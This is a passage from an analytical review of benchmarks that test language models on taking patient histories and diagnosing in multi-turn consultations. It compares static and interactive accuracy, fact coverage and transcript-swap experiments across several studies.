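Much of the sevenfold gap between doctors and Gemini in information gained per question probably came from the replies, since their questions seem to have been similar. Qiao and colleagues checked how often the next question was of a kind that real doctors tended to ask at that point. Gemini 3 Pro asked such a question on 55% of the turns they examined, compared with 58.5% in the real consultations. A real patient may volunteer several facts at once, whereas the simulator matches each question to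 one of 100 question types and reveals only the facts that belong to that type. It deflects questions that fit none of them. DistilBERT may also respond differently to real patients' wording than to the simulator's templates.

The formula adds up the drops in entropy but leaves out the rises, so it can overstate how much a conversation has reduced uncertainty. If the entropy falls from 2.0 to 1.5, rises back to 2.0 and falls to 1.5 again, uncertainty has dropped by 0.5 overall, but the formula gives a total gain of 1.0. A consultation that keeps changing the likely diagnosis can therefore score higher than one that narrows it down steadily.

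Qiao and colleagues also combine coverage with speed in a single score. For each diagnosis, they list up to 12 facts that doctors typically need, then calculate:

completion = (share of needed facts obtained) × 20 / (turns before diagnosis)

A score of 0.8 could mean obtaining 80% of the facts in 20 turns or 40% in 10. The paper mistakenly describes 1.0 as obtaining every fact on the first turn, but the formula gives 20 for that and 1.0 for obtaining every fact by turn 20. Real consultations scored 1.785, and the models scored between 0.52 and 0.81.

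The real consultations contained 13.1 messages on average. If half of these were the doctor's questions, a score of 1.785 corresponds to about 58% of the needed facts in six or seven turns. Some models may have obtained at least as many of these facts as the doctors did, but more slowly. Separate figures for coverage and turns would show whether they did.

DeepSeek-R1 had a completion score of 0.81, and the Qwen3-235B version that Gong and colleagues used scored 0.71. The version of Qwen that reasons before answering scored 0.77, which closes more than half of the gap. So part of R1's advantage in questioning patients may come from reasoning before answering rather than from anything particular to DeepSeek's model.

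A secondary measure tracks how early the model obtains facts that experts marked as key. It divides the turn on which each fact appeared by the length of the consultation and subtracts the average from 1. If chest pain comes up on turn 4 and the model makes its diagnosis on turn 8, the score for that fact is 0.5. If the consultation continued until turn 16, the score would be 0.75, even though the chest pain came up no sooner. Dividing by the fixed budget of 20 turns instead would avoid this.

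Qiao and colleagues also measure the delay between the turn on which a model has all the facts needed for a diagnosis and the turn on which it first gives that diagnosis a probability of at least 15%. The delay was 0.15 for GPT-5.1, 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.24 for Qwen3-32B. If these figures are in turns, as the formula implies, the models recognised the diagnosis almost as soon as they had the evidence. The measure presumably excludes consultations in which a model never collected all the facts, and these may be the cases in which models did worst.

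### Accuracy over time when the facts are supplied

In Fang and colleagues' benchmark, MINT, models do not ask for information. Every model receives the same facts at the same turn, so any difference between models comes from when and how they answer. The table compares GPT-5-mini's results on the MedQA cases with those of two other models. All three saw the question at the start.

| Model | Full case at once | First answer | Final answer | No answer by the end |
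|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 0.8% |
| o4-mini | 95.3% | 76.3% | 93.6% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 21.7% |

The three models scored within 1.4 points of each other on the full case, but Claude's first answers were correct about 11 percentage points more often. Claude also answered later. In cases that took nine turns, it first answered on turn 6.5 on average, compared with 4.1 for o4-mini and 3.7 for GPT-5-mini.

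Claude's advantage depends on how one counts the cases it never answered. Fang and colleagues calculate accuracy only from the answers a model gave, and Claude gave none in about 130 of the 600 cases. If those counted as failures, its first-answer accuracy would be about 69% and its final accuracy about 73%, compared with 76% and 94% for GPT-5-mini. A clinician with incomplete information can be right to decline to answer, but Claude had seen the complete case by the last turn.

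Most early errors were later corrected. GPT-5-mini changed a wrong first answer to a correct final one in 20.0% of cases and did the reverse in only 1.7%. As a result, the accuracy of its first answers stopped rising after a few turns, while the accuracy of its current answer kept rising as it received more facts. A graph showing only one of these measures would be misleading.

Fang and colleagues also moved the laboratory results to different points in the case. When the results came on turn 2, GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on that turn in 75.0% of cases. The figure was 13.9% when they came in the middle and 8.3% when they came at the end. But the share of first answers that were correct barely changed, at 76.8% with early results, 77.6% with results in the middle and 77.1% with results at the end.

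Fang and colleagues nevertheless warn that premature answers cause a "catastrophic" drop of up to 23.3 points, which they say holding back the laboratory results would prevent. But that figure matches the gap between two of Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores in their data, 92.4% when it saw the question last and 69.1% on its first answers when it saw the question first. The laboratory results came late both times, so the difference comes from the timing of the question.

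Munnangi and Savage also test how well models answer, but in conversations where the patient asks the questions. In ThReadMed-QA, their set of Reddit conversations, a judge model scored each reply out of 100 by comparing it with the physician's. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 began at 75.2 and 72.3, with overlapping confidence intervals. By the patient's third question, they had fallen to 59.0 and 47.3. GPT-4o fell less, from 58.2 to 50.2. As in MedQA-Followup, models with similar starting scores diverged even though they only had to answer questions.

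The scores for the first three questions come from the same 238 conversations, so the selection effect does not apply to this decline. It could affect the later turns, because only 109 conversations have a fourth question, 61 a fifth and 40 a sixth. GPT-5's partial recovery to 61.4 on those questions may simply reflect which conversations lasted that long.

Munnangi and Savage tested whether the models' own earlier mistakes caused the decline by replacing each model's previous replies with the physician's. Claude Haiku's score on the third question rose slightly, from 47.3 to 50.8, but GPT-5's fell from 59.0 to 50.0. They conclude that most of the decline came from the follow-up questions being harder. Sometimes the patient's follow-up is just a thank-you. If the physician's reply to it mentions a warning sign to watch for, a model that replies politely but omits the sign loses marks.

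GPT-5 gave a wrong reply 38.6% of the time after another wrong reply, but only 6.3% of the time after a correct one. Munnangi and Savage interpret this as one error leading to the next. The same pattern would appear if some conversations were about harder problems, since both replies in them would likely be wrong. The experiment with the physicians' replies supports this simpler explanation for GPT-5, because removing its earlier mistakes did not improve its later answers.

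## Why models with equal static scores come apart

A static test gives every model the complete record, so static accuracy depends only on synthesis, the step from known facts to a diagnosis. Interactive accuracy also depends on gathering, which means choosing questions and tests that reveal the facts. Two models with equal static scores can therefore differ in conversation if one gathers better evidence.

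In symbols, let h be a transcript that a consultation could produce. G(h) is the probability that the model's questioning leads to that transcript, and S(h) is the probability that the model then makes the right diagnosis. Summing over all possible transcripts gives:

interactive accuracy = Σ G(h) × S(h)

static accuracy = S(complete record)

G appears only in the first formula, so nothing in a static score depends on how the model asks questions.

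A simpler version shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a case turns on one decisive fact, such as the trip taken by the man with painful urination. Let g be the share of consultations in which a model uncovers that fact, a its accuracy when it has the fact, and b its accuracy when it doesn't. Then:

interactive accuracy = g × a + (1 − g) × b

Two models that are both right 80% of the time with the key fact and 30% without it will both score 80% on the full record. If one uncovers the fact in 70% of consultations and the other in 40%, they score 65% and 50% in conversation. The 15-point gap is the difference in how often they uncover the fact multiplied by the difference in accuracy with and without it, or 0.3 × 0.5. When a model can guess the diagnosis from the opening line, its accuracy without the fact is high and better questions matter less. If that accuracy were 60% for both models,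 their scores would be only 6 points apart.

Models with equal static scores can also differ in how they handle an incomplete history. One might name the most common cause, while another declines to commit to a diagnosis. A gap on an inquiry test therefore doesn't prove that the higher-scoring model asks better questions. To find that out, researchers have to hold either the questioning or the diagnosing fixed and vary the other.

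Models that score nearly alike in conversation can also differ in how many turns they take and how much evidence they collect. *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) ran simulated psychiatric interviews with a limit of 20 turns. With GPT 5.6 Terra as both patient and judge, GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash diagnosed between 71% and 76% of patients correctly. GPT 5.4 took about 15 turns on average, and the other two took seven or eight. With the extra turns, GPT 5.4 collected 73% of the evidence its diagnoses required, compared with 69% for Claude and 67% for Gemini.

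### What seven models lose when they have to ask

Ravenda and colleagues first measured how much accuracy each model lost without the full record, then held the questioning fixed. The table gives their results on the 1,000 journal cases, counting partly correct diagnoses as successes. The last column shows how each model did when it read consultations conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash.

| Model | Full record | Own questions | Loss in points | GLM's questions |
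|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 | 44.9% |

DeepSeek and Gemini have nearly equal static scores, but Gemini loses 11.4 points more than DeepSeek when the test moves to conversation. Partial credit does not explain this difference. When only fully correct diagnoses count, the gap between their conversation scores is slightly wider, with DeepSeek at 32.7% and Gemini at 19.2%. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite also plays the patient and grades the diagnoses in this benchmark, so any bias towards its own answers would have made the gap look smaller.

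GPT-6 Luna ranks first of the seven models with the full record but third in conversation. It leads GLM by 4.2 points on the static test and trails it by 7.0 when both must ask for information. The gap between the best and worst models grows only slightly, from 28.8 points with the full record to 32.5 in conversation. For these models, the inquiry test changes individual positions more than it spreads out the scores.

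The number of questions explains little of the difference between the models' scores. Gemini usually stopped after 20 to 25 turns and may have missed some findings as a result, but GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 both used nearly all 50 turns and their scores still differed by more than 20 points. GLM requested markedly more examinations and tests than any other model.

Ravenda and colleagues also compared successful and failed consultations by the same model. The failed consultations were no shorter, and for most models they ran slightly longer and included about one more test. They conclude that what a model asks matters more than how much it asks. Comparing different models supports this conclusion better than comparing one model's successes and failures, because a difficult case tends to produce both more questions and more wrong diagnoses.

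Accuracy in conversation also varied by specialty. Averaged over the seven models, it was 26.9% for lung disease, 51.6% for endocrinology and 58.0% for obstetrics and gynaecology, though the last had only 17 cases. Ravenda and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends partly on how far the opening complaint is from the decisive evidence. In lung disease, that evidence is often a scan, a breathing test or an exposure at work, which the model has to seek out. In obstetrics, the referral already narrows the possibilities. This fits the simple formula, in which questioning matters most when b is low. But these scores come only from conversation, and the lung cases may also have been harder with the full record.

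### Giving every model the same interview

To separate information gathering from synthesis, Ravenda and colleagues gave a second model the transcripts of GLM 5.3 Flash, the most accurate model in conversation. Each transcript included the instructions, the referral, and every question, test order, reply, result and image, but not GLM's hidden reasoning or final diagnosis. They presented GLM's messages as the second model's own, as if it had asked the questions itself. They then told the second model to end the consultation and give a diagnosis, which the usual judge graded.

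DeepSeek scored 54.1% on these transcripts and Gemini 52.2%. The gap between them fell from 11.8 points to 1.9 once neither model had to ask the questions. This is the most direct evidence that two models with the same static score can perform differently on multi-turn tests because of how they gather information.

The range across all seven models fell from 32.5 points to 11.4. The three weakest models gained most, between 19.2 and 24.4 points, recovering about two thirds or slightly more of what they had lost by asking their own questions. DeepSeek gained only 3.8 points, which suggests that its own questions were nearly as useful to it as GLM's. GPT-6 Luna rose to 56.3%, slightly above GLM's 54.4%, though the difference was not statistically significant. It could evidently interpret the evidence at least as well as GLM, so it placed third in conversation mainly because of its questions.

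The fall to 11.4 points probably overstates how similar the models are at synthesis. They differed by 28.8 points when given the full record, even though they all had the same evidence then too. Some narrowing is expected because a strong model can't use findings that GLM never obtained. But the transcripts also contain some of GLM's synthesis, including its written interpretations of the images, which would help a model that reads X-rays badly. The order of the questions also gives hints. If GLM asked about travel to the tropics and then ordered a blood smear for malaria, a weaker model could infer which diagnosis GLM was testing for.

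The experiment also used only one interviewer, GLM. Ravenda and colleagues could have given DeepSeek the transcripts of Gemini's consultations to see whether its accuracy fell to about Gemini's level. A large fall would confirm that Gemini's questions were the problem. If DeepSeek stayed well ahead, that would mean it was better than Gemini at diagnosing from limited evidence, a difference that GLM's fuller interviews would not reveal.

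### The accuracy that better questions did not recover

Even with GLM's transcripts, every model scored well below its static accuracy. The shortfall was 21.0 points for DeepSeek and 22.5 for Gemini, and across the seven models it ranged from 9.9 for Llama 4 Scout to 27.6 for GPT-6 Luna. Ravenda and colleagues attribute it to evidence that even the best interviewer failed to obtain. The pattern is consistent with that explanation, because the models that make the most use of a complete record can lose the most accuracy when part of it is missing.

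Some of the missing evidence may be nearly equivalent to the answer. The full record contains every test the treating doctors documented, which for many of these patients includes a biopsy or another definitive result. In conversation, a model gets a biopsy result only if it orders a biopsy, and it is unlikely to do so until it is considering a diagnosis that a biopsy could confirm. A model's static accuracy is an upper bound on its accuracy in conversation, but even a very good clinician starting from one sentence might not get close to that bound.

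The form of the evidence also differs. The static version presents the history and results in one prompt, while a transcript spreads the same facts over dozens of messages, among failed requests and questions that led nowhere. Ravenda and colleagues call the whole difference between static and interactive accuracy the "gathering loss", but part of it may come from reading a long conversation, as it apparently did for GPT-4 in CRAFT-MD. They could measure that part by rewriting GLM's transcripts as ordinary case records and retesting the models.

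### Near-ties on cases from MedQA

The *Hx2Dx* cases are unusual, and models' static scores on them are far below the maximum. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* uses 200 cases adapted from MedQA, which are closer to the exam questions on which developers quote scores. It reports each model's accuracy when given all the facts, its accuracy after up to 16 turns of questioning, and its coverage.

| Model | All facts given | Coverage | Own questions |
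|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 92.5% | 44.3% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.0% | 33.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.5% | 37.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.5% | 41.7% | 54.0% |
| Meditron3-8B | 68.0% | 28.7% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 47.8% | 57.5% |

DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-5-mini differ by one case out of 200 when they have all the facts. When they have to ask for them, DeepSeek leads by 19 cases and collects more of the facts. The results go in the same direction for the benchmark's other four sources of cases. Averaged over all five, GPT-5-mini leads by 4.1 points when given the facts and trails by 5.8 points when it has to obtain them. It collects about 40% of the facts on average, compared with 56% for DeepSeek.

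The gap between Meditron3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B widens much more, from one point to 37. The pair is informative because Meditron is Llama-3.1-8B with further training on clinical data. After that training, its accuracy on these written cases was about the same, but it was far worse at conducting a consultation. Meditron obtained 28.7% of the facts, compared with 47.8% for Llama.

Meditron probably has another problem besides missing facts. Its coverage was only about four points lower than GPT-5-mini's, yet it kept less than a third of its static accuracy, while GPT-5-mini kept two thirds. Meditron may be particularly bad at diagnosing from partial evidence, or it may have trouble following the rules of the conversation, as some other medically trained models do.

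This experiment doesn't include a transcript swap like the one in *Hx2Dx*, so its results don't show how much of either gap comes from the questions. One would expect lower coverage from a weaker interviewer, but lower coverage doesn't show that the missing facts were the ones that mattered.

### A small model asks and a larger one diagnoses

*Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* separates the two roles in another experiment, which uses the REFINE procedure. One model asks the questions, and another organises the answers, makes the diagnosis and checks whether the findings support it. The experiment covers all four ways of assigning GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-7B to these roles. Qwen2.5-7B is a much smaller model that scores 60.5% on the MedQA cases when given all the facts.

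| Asks | Diagnoses and checks | Coverage, all five sources | Accuracy, MedQA cases | Accuracy, all five sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0% | 45.5% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 54.0% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 56.4% | 68.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 63.9% | 76.5% | 58.2% |

The best results come when the small Qwen model asks the questions and GPT-5-mini makes the diagnosis. GPT-5-mini scores higher with Qwen's questions than with its own, by 8.5 points on the MedQA cases and 6.7 on average. A model can therefore be much worse than another at synthesis and still ask more useful questions.

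However, Qwen had help from GPT-5-mini, which acted as the checker and listed the missing findings. With this help, Qwen's coverage rose from 46.0% to 63.9%. When Qwen is the checker for both models, it obtains fewer facts than GPT-5-mini. Its strength seems to be continuing to ask questions when a better model identifies what to look for. But it doesn't depend entirely on that help. In the ordinary test, which has no checker, Qwen obtained 43.5% of the facts in the MedQA cases, compared with 33.0% for GPT-5-mini.

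The choice of diagnosing model affected accuracy far more than the choice of questioner. Replacing Qwen with GPT-5-mini as the diagnosing model raised average accuracy by 24.4 points when GPT-5-mini asked the questions and by 31.6 points when Qwen did. Replacing the questioner changed accuracy by at most 6.7 points, and by only half a point when Qwen made the diagnosis. In the simple formula, a better questioner adds little when the diagnosing model's accuracy hardly improves with extra facts. Differences in gathering matter most between DeepSeek and Gemini because those two are closely matched at synthesis, unlike Qwen and GPT-5-mini.

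### Giving every interview to the same reader

Zhang and colleagues ran the opposite control to Ravenda and colleagues. They kept each system's consultations fixed and changed only the model that read them. In one condition, each of the eight systems diagnosed its own patients. In the other, DeepSeek-V3 made every diagnosis from the transcripts, with the same prompt and settings. The score is F1, calculated here on diagnoses instead of questions, because a case can have more than one correct diagnosis.

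Changing the reader changed how the eight systems ranked. Of the 28 possible pairs, five (18%) switched order on the hospital-record cases and 10 (36%) on the cases from online consultations. The questions and the patients' answers were identical in both conditions, so the reversals come entirely from differences in how the exchanges were read.

One reversal involves GPT-5.4 and Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical, a medically trained model. On the online cases, GPT-5.4 scored 30.9% with its own diagnoses and UltraMedical 20.8%. When DeepSeek-V3 made the diagnoses from their consultations instead, GPT-5.4 rose to 35.5% and UltraMedical to 39.5%, which moved UltraMedical from seventh place to third. UltraMedical's consultations gave DeepSeek-V3 more useful information than GPT-5.4's did, although GPT-5.4 ranked higher on the systems' own diagnoses.

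Giving every system the same reader also brought the scores closer together. The range across the eight systems fell from 22.0 points to 8.3 on the online cases and from 23.8 to 13.2 on the hospital cases, so differences in reading accounted for about 62% and 45% of the original ranges. In *Hx2Dx*, about two thirds of the range disappeared when the models shared an interviewer. These proportions come from different models, cases and scores, and they need not add up to 100%, because good questions and good reading reinforce each other. The experiments show that either questioning or reading can account for much of the gap between two models in conversation.

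All eight systems, including GPT-5.4, scored higher with DeepSeek-V3's diagnoses than with their own. DeepSeek-V3 might be the best diagnostician of the group, but it also judges whether a diagnosis matches the reference, and it may be more likely to accept diagnoses in its own wording. Such a bias could raise all the scores, but it wouldn't easily explain why UltraMedical gained 18.6 points on the online cases and GLM-5 gained 3.8.

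A fixed reader also lets researchers test whether training has improved a model's questions. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with rewards for relevant questions and for histories that led to the right diagnosis. DeepSeek-V3 read transcripts from before and after this training, and its diagnosis score on the hospital cases rose from 33.1% to 44.6%. Since the reader was the same, the improvement came from the consultations. On the online cases, the gain was only 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

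### Losing accuracy without asking worse questions

Some models do badly in conversation for reasons other than missed facts. *KlinikeBench* reports another near-tie on static cases, between DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash. From a written summary of the patient's history, V4 Pro diagnosed 63.9% of cases correctly and V4 Flash 64.2%. In conversation, they scored 29.4% and 18.0%, even though they asked about 87.8% and 81.3% of the topics that the clinicians who wrote the cases considered essential. GPT-5.4 asked about only 73.5% of those topics but made the right diagnosis 80.2% of the time.

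The difference may come from how well each model uses the tools. In this benchmark, a model orders tests and records its diagnosis by issuing commands, so a model that has trouble with the commands will miss test results even if it questions the patient well. GPT-5.4 completed all the required commands in 53.2% of cases, compared with 13.8% for V4 Pro and 9.3% for V4 Flash.

Three models in *KlinikeBench* scored higher in conversation than on the written version: GPT-5.4 by 12.9 points, GPT-5.4-mini by 8.7 and GPT-4o-mini by 2.4. In conversation, a model can order tests and so get evidence missing from the written summary, which covers the complaint, past illnesses, medicines, allergies and family history. Static accuracy is an upper bound on conversational accuracy only when the static version includes all the evidence, as it does in *Hx2Dx*.

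Models may also gather enough evidence and then fail to commit to a diagnosis. *MedRoundsQA* reports a manual review of 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that reviewers considered decisive. In 40%, it hedged between diagnoses or recommended further investigation, even when it had enough evidence to decide. Another 13% ended in a diagnosis that was too broad, and in 9% the model never gave a usable one. A consultation could fall into more than one group. Asking better questions would directly address only the first group, although some models may hedge because they are missing information.

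Other failures have almost nothing to do with medicine. *AutoMedic* (Oh, Park and Kim, 2025) turned six sets of exam questions into simulated patients and gave each model up to 20 turns. The model had to use one set of tags for questions to the patient and another for requests for test results. DeepSeek-R1-70B and Med42-v2-70B, a medically trained model, lost the most accuracy. In the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 ends a consultation abruptly, and Med42 writes the patient's and the staff's replies itself instead of waiting for them.

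Except for HuatuoGPT-o1, the medically trained models in *AutoMedic* did worse in conversation than most general-purpose models. Oh and colleagues suspect that training on exam questions weakens a model's ability to hold a conversation. Meditron's collapse fits this explanation, and comparing it with Llama-3.1-8B is cleaner because the two started out as the same model. This kind of failure still matters to anyone who wants to use the model with patients, but developers could perhaps fix it without teaching the model to take a better history.

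### When static scores do predict interactive ones

Oh and colleagues found that every model lost accuracy when it had to ask questions in conversation, but models with high exam scores generally still scored relatively high. The correlation between static and interactive accuracy was 0.75 across all models, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. It was 0.94 for the proprietary models and 0.63 for the open medical ones.

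These correlations may make static scores look more informative than they are. Oh and colleagues tested only two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and a correlation across two points would always be 1 or −1, so their calculation must treat each model's result on each set of questions as a separate point. Some sets are much harder than others and lower both static and multi-turn scores, which produces a correlation even if the models are equally good. *AutoMedic* also shows the answer options at the end of each conversation, which helps a model that has missed the decisive fact, so asking poor questions lowers its score less.

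*MedRoundsQA* avoids both problems because it tests every model on the same 1,387 cases and gives no answer options. Static and interactive accuracy still have a correlation of about 0.77 across its 15 models. If one model scores 35% on the static test and another scores 70%, the first is very unlikely to do better on the interactive test.

The correlation between static and interactive scores is much less useful for choosing between models with similar static scores. Eight of the 15 models score between 60% and 68% on the written cases, but their interactive scores range from 24.7% to 36.4%. Of these eight, the two with the lowest static scores, MiniMax-M2.5 and HuatuoGPT, have the highest interactive scores. Most of the overall correlation comes from the large gap between strong and weak models, so it is compatible with almost any interactive ranking among models with similar static scores.

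However, some models with similar static scores also score similarly in conversation. In the same band, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash are within two points of each other on the written cases and within five in conversation. MiniMax-M2.5 and HuatuoGPT are also close on both tests. The three weakest models in *Hx2Dx* score between 55.1% and 57.9% with the full record and between 21.9% and 25.7% when they have to ask. They come from three different developers, so a shared design alone doesn't explain their similar scores.

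Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-32B also score nearly alike on the MedQA cases, one point apart when given all the facts and two points apart when they have to ask for them. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* finds that the larger models in the Qwen2.5 family diagnose better than the smaller ones but obtain only slightly more facts. If models from one developer learn to ask questions in much the same way, a near-tie between them is more likely to persist in conversation. But Meditron and Llama-3.1-8B are more closely related than the two Qwen models, and their near-tie did not persist. Models with equal static scores may or may not differ widely in conversation, and the only way to find out is to test both in a format where they have to ask questions.

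## When coverage and correct diagnosis disagree

Coverage and accuracy can rank the same models in opposite orders. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, GPT-5 collected a smaller share of the facts than any of the four Qwen2.5 models but diagnosed far more patients correctly. These results are averages across the benchmark's five sources of cases.

| Model | Coverage | Accuracy, own questions | Accuracy, all facts given |
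|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 56.8% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39.8% | 40.7% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.4% | 32.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.6% | 29.8% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.1% | 22.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.9% | 16.9% | 26.1% |

The last column explains most of the reversal. The Qwen models often get the diagnosis wrong even when given every fact, so the extra facts they collect help little.

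### Right answers after few questions

GPT-5 did best on the cases adapted from MedQA, where it diagnosed 78.0% of patients correctly with only 31.3% of the facts. These cases have about 28 facts on average, so it typically had eight or nine of them.

A model can reach the correct diagnosis from so little information in several ways. A few facts may settle the case, and a skilled doctor would ask about those first. The model may also be guessing the most common cause, such as chlamydia for painful urination, in which case it would give the same answer to a man with a kidney stone. Or it may have memorized the case, since MedQA is public. Accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

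One way to check for pattern matching is to give patients with different conditions the same opening complaint. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated patients who have up to four conditions, all of which the model has to name. In one experiment, each patient with two conditions was matched with a patient who had the same opening complaint but only one condition. Kesmen and colleagues found that models settle on the diagnosis the opening suggests, keep asking about it, and find a second condition mainly when information they already have points to it.

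On the cases built from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patient records, GPT-5.6 gave exactly the right answer for 27% of patients with one condition and 6% of those with two. A benchmark that accepts any one true condition would count many of the incomplete answers as correct.

A correct diagnosis doesn't make the treatment safe either. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) lists cases in which a model suggested an antidepressant without asking about drug allergies, or discussed new epilepsy medicines without asking about kidney function or current prescriptions. These omissions wouldn't lower a model's score on a test that marks only the diagnosis. A model could correctly tell the man with painful urination that he has chlamydia and still recommend an antibiotic he is allergic to, or miss a fever that meant he should be seen the same day.

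### Wrong answers after many questions

The smallest Qwen model shows the opposite mismatch. On the skin cases in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Qwen2.5-3B obtained 74.1% of the facts but diagnosed only 11.5% of patients correctly, while GPT-5 obtained 54.9% of the facts and diagnosed 75.0% correctly. Even with all the facts, Qwen diagnosed only 24.0% of patients correctly, so better questions could not have helped it much.

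A stronger model can also have high coverage but miss the one fact that matters. In the example rubric for the man with painful urination, a model that asked about everything except other partners would have a weighted coverage of 75% but no reason to doubt his answer about condoms.

Longer consultations don't solve this. In *Hx2Dx*, most models' failed consultations ran slightly longer than their successful ones, which Ravenda and colleagues take as a sign of uncertainty or an unfocused search. The comparison counts turns rather than facts, and it is little help in judging the two models that used almost all 50 turns regardless of outcome. Still, the result makes it unlikely that these models fail simply because they stop too soon.

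Ravenda and colleagues describe two errors that fit this pattern. In premature closure, a doctor commits to a diagnosis before obtaining the finding that would decide the case. In anchoring, a doctor pursues an early idea for any number of turns without looking for evidence against it.

Kesmen and colleagues have more direct evidence. They compared GPT-5.6 with a decision tree that always picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. GPT-5.6 asked more questions than the tree but got less information from them. Further questioning mostly added wrong diagnoses rather than the correct ones still missing from the set.

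### How closely the two scores are related

Zhang and colleagues measured the relationship between questioning and correct diagnosis on cases where DeepSeek-V3 made every diagnosis, so differences in the models' own diagnostic ability can't obscure it. They scored questioning by F1, which falls when a model asks unnecessary questions as well as when its coverage is poor. The table gives the correlation between F1 and the diagnosis score.

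| | Hospital records | Online consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Across the averages of eight systems | 0.566 | 0.303 |
| Across individual cases | 0.147 | 0.101 |

With only eight systems, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be distinguishable from chance. One of the eight is the model that Zhang and colleagues trained to do well on both scores. Without it, the correlation between the published averages for the online cases is about −0.1.

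The correlations for individual cases rest on far more data, but they are weak: the questioning score accounts for only 1% to 2% of the variation in the diagnosis score. Some of that weakness is noise, because a case has fewer than two reference diagnoses on average, so its diagnosis score can take only a few values. But the mismatches can be large. After training, the model's questioning score on a case of abdominal pain rose by 22.5 points while its diagnosis score fell by 0.7. On a case resembling jaundice, the diagnosis score rose by 43.3 points while the questioning score fell by 1.2.

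*Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* concludes that accuracy generally rises with coverage across models and questioning strategies. But for the ten models' ordinary results alone, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.25. The correlation falls to about −0.27 without Meditron3-8B, which comes last on both measures. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

The relationship between coverage and correct diagnosis is clearer when individual consultations are compared. On the two sources of rare and difficult cases, successful consultations had higher coverage than failed ones under all three questioning strategies examined. This analysis pooled three models. Under the ordinary strategy, GPT-5-mini had the lowest coverage but supplied at least half of the successes, which should have hidden or reversed the pattern. The pattern appeared anyway, which suggests that more facts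 do help a given model on hard cases. But coverage in this benchmark includes test results, which can nearly reveal the diagnosis, whereas Zhang and colleagues score only questions. Some cases may also be easier both to investigate and to diagnose.

### MedRoundsQA

*MedRoundsQA* shows the sharpest contrast between coverage and accuracy. It turned exam and journal cases into records with 24 fields, such as the timing of symptoms, tobacco use and family history. GPT-4o filled in the fields, and three resident physicians corrected them. DeepSeek-Chat plays the patient, and each doctor model has up to 20 turns. Coverage is the share of a record's filled fields that the model's questions uncover.

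Kimi-K2.5 had the highest accuracy of the 15 models, 41.9%, but covered only 14.0% of the fields. HuatuoGPT covered the most fields, 37.2%, and had an accuracy of 35.9%. Across all 15 models, the correlation between coverage and accuracy is about −0.14. Kimi-K2.5 was also the most accurate model when given the full record, so its lead resembles GPT-5's.

However, a model with low coverage can still have enough evidence for a diagnosis, because each doctor model starts with a note containing the examination and test findings. In the sample record, a 55-year-old smoker has emphysema, and the note would include a chest X-ray showing overinflated lungs and a flattened diaphragm. A model could diagnose emphysema without asking whether he smokes.

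*MedRoundsQA* attributes Kimi's low coverage (14%) to asking relatively few questions, but Kimi averaged 13.7 turns and HuatuoGPT only 10.2. The sample record has 12 filled fields, so 14% coverage would be fewer than two fields. Covering so few in almost 14 turns suggests that Kimi kept asking about the same symptoms, or that the judge model was strict about which questions counted.

HuatuoGPT's accuracy is doubtful too. In a separate analysis with a 12-turn limit, it scored 28.1% on easy cases, 16.1% on medium ones and 5.3% on hard ones, so its overall accuracy there must have been below 28.1%. Raising the limit to 20 turns probably doesn't explain the rise to 35.9%, because the model averaged only about ten. Without HuatuoGPT, the correlation across the other 14 models is about −0.45, which could still be due to chance.

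The later questions most models asked were relevant to the patient but seldom changed the diagnosis, which fits the finding that accuracy leveled off after about 6 to 12 turns.

The same facts can also be more or less useful depending on how the patient describes them. *MedRoundsQA* ran each case with patients who differed in education, fluency, occupation and mood but had the same record. Accuracy was 7 to 8 points lower with the least educated patients than with the most educated. In one heart failure case, a patient talked about eating too much salt, and the model suggested digestive problems. A more articulate version of the patient mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling, which led the model to ask about breathlessness when lying down and reach the right diagnosis. A vague answer and a precise one could fill the same field in the record, so they would count equally toward coverage.

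### Whether checklists penalise expertise

A more basic objection to coverage is that it could rank a beginner above an experienced doctor. The experienced doctor skips questions whose answers won't change the diagnosis, while the beginner asks them all. GPT-5's low coverage could therefore be a sign of skill.

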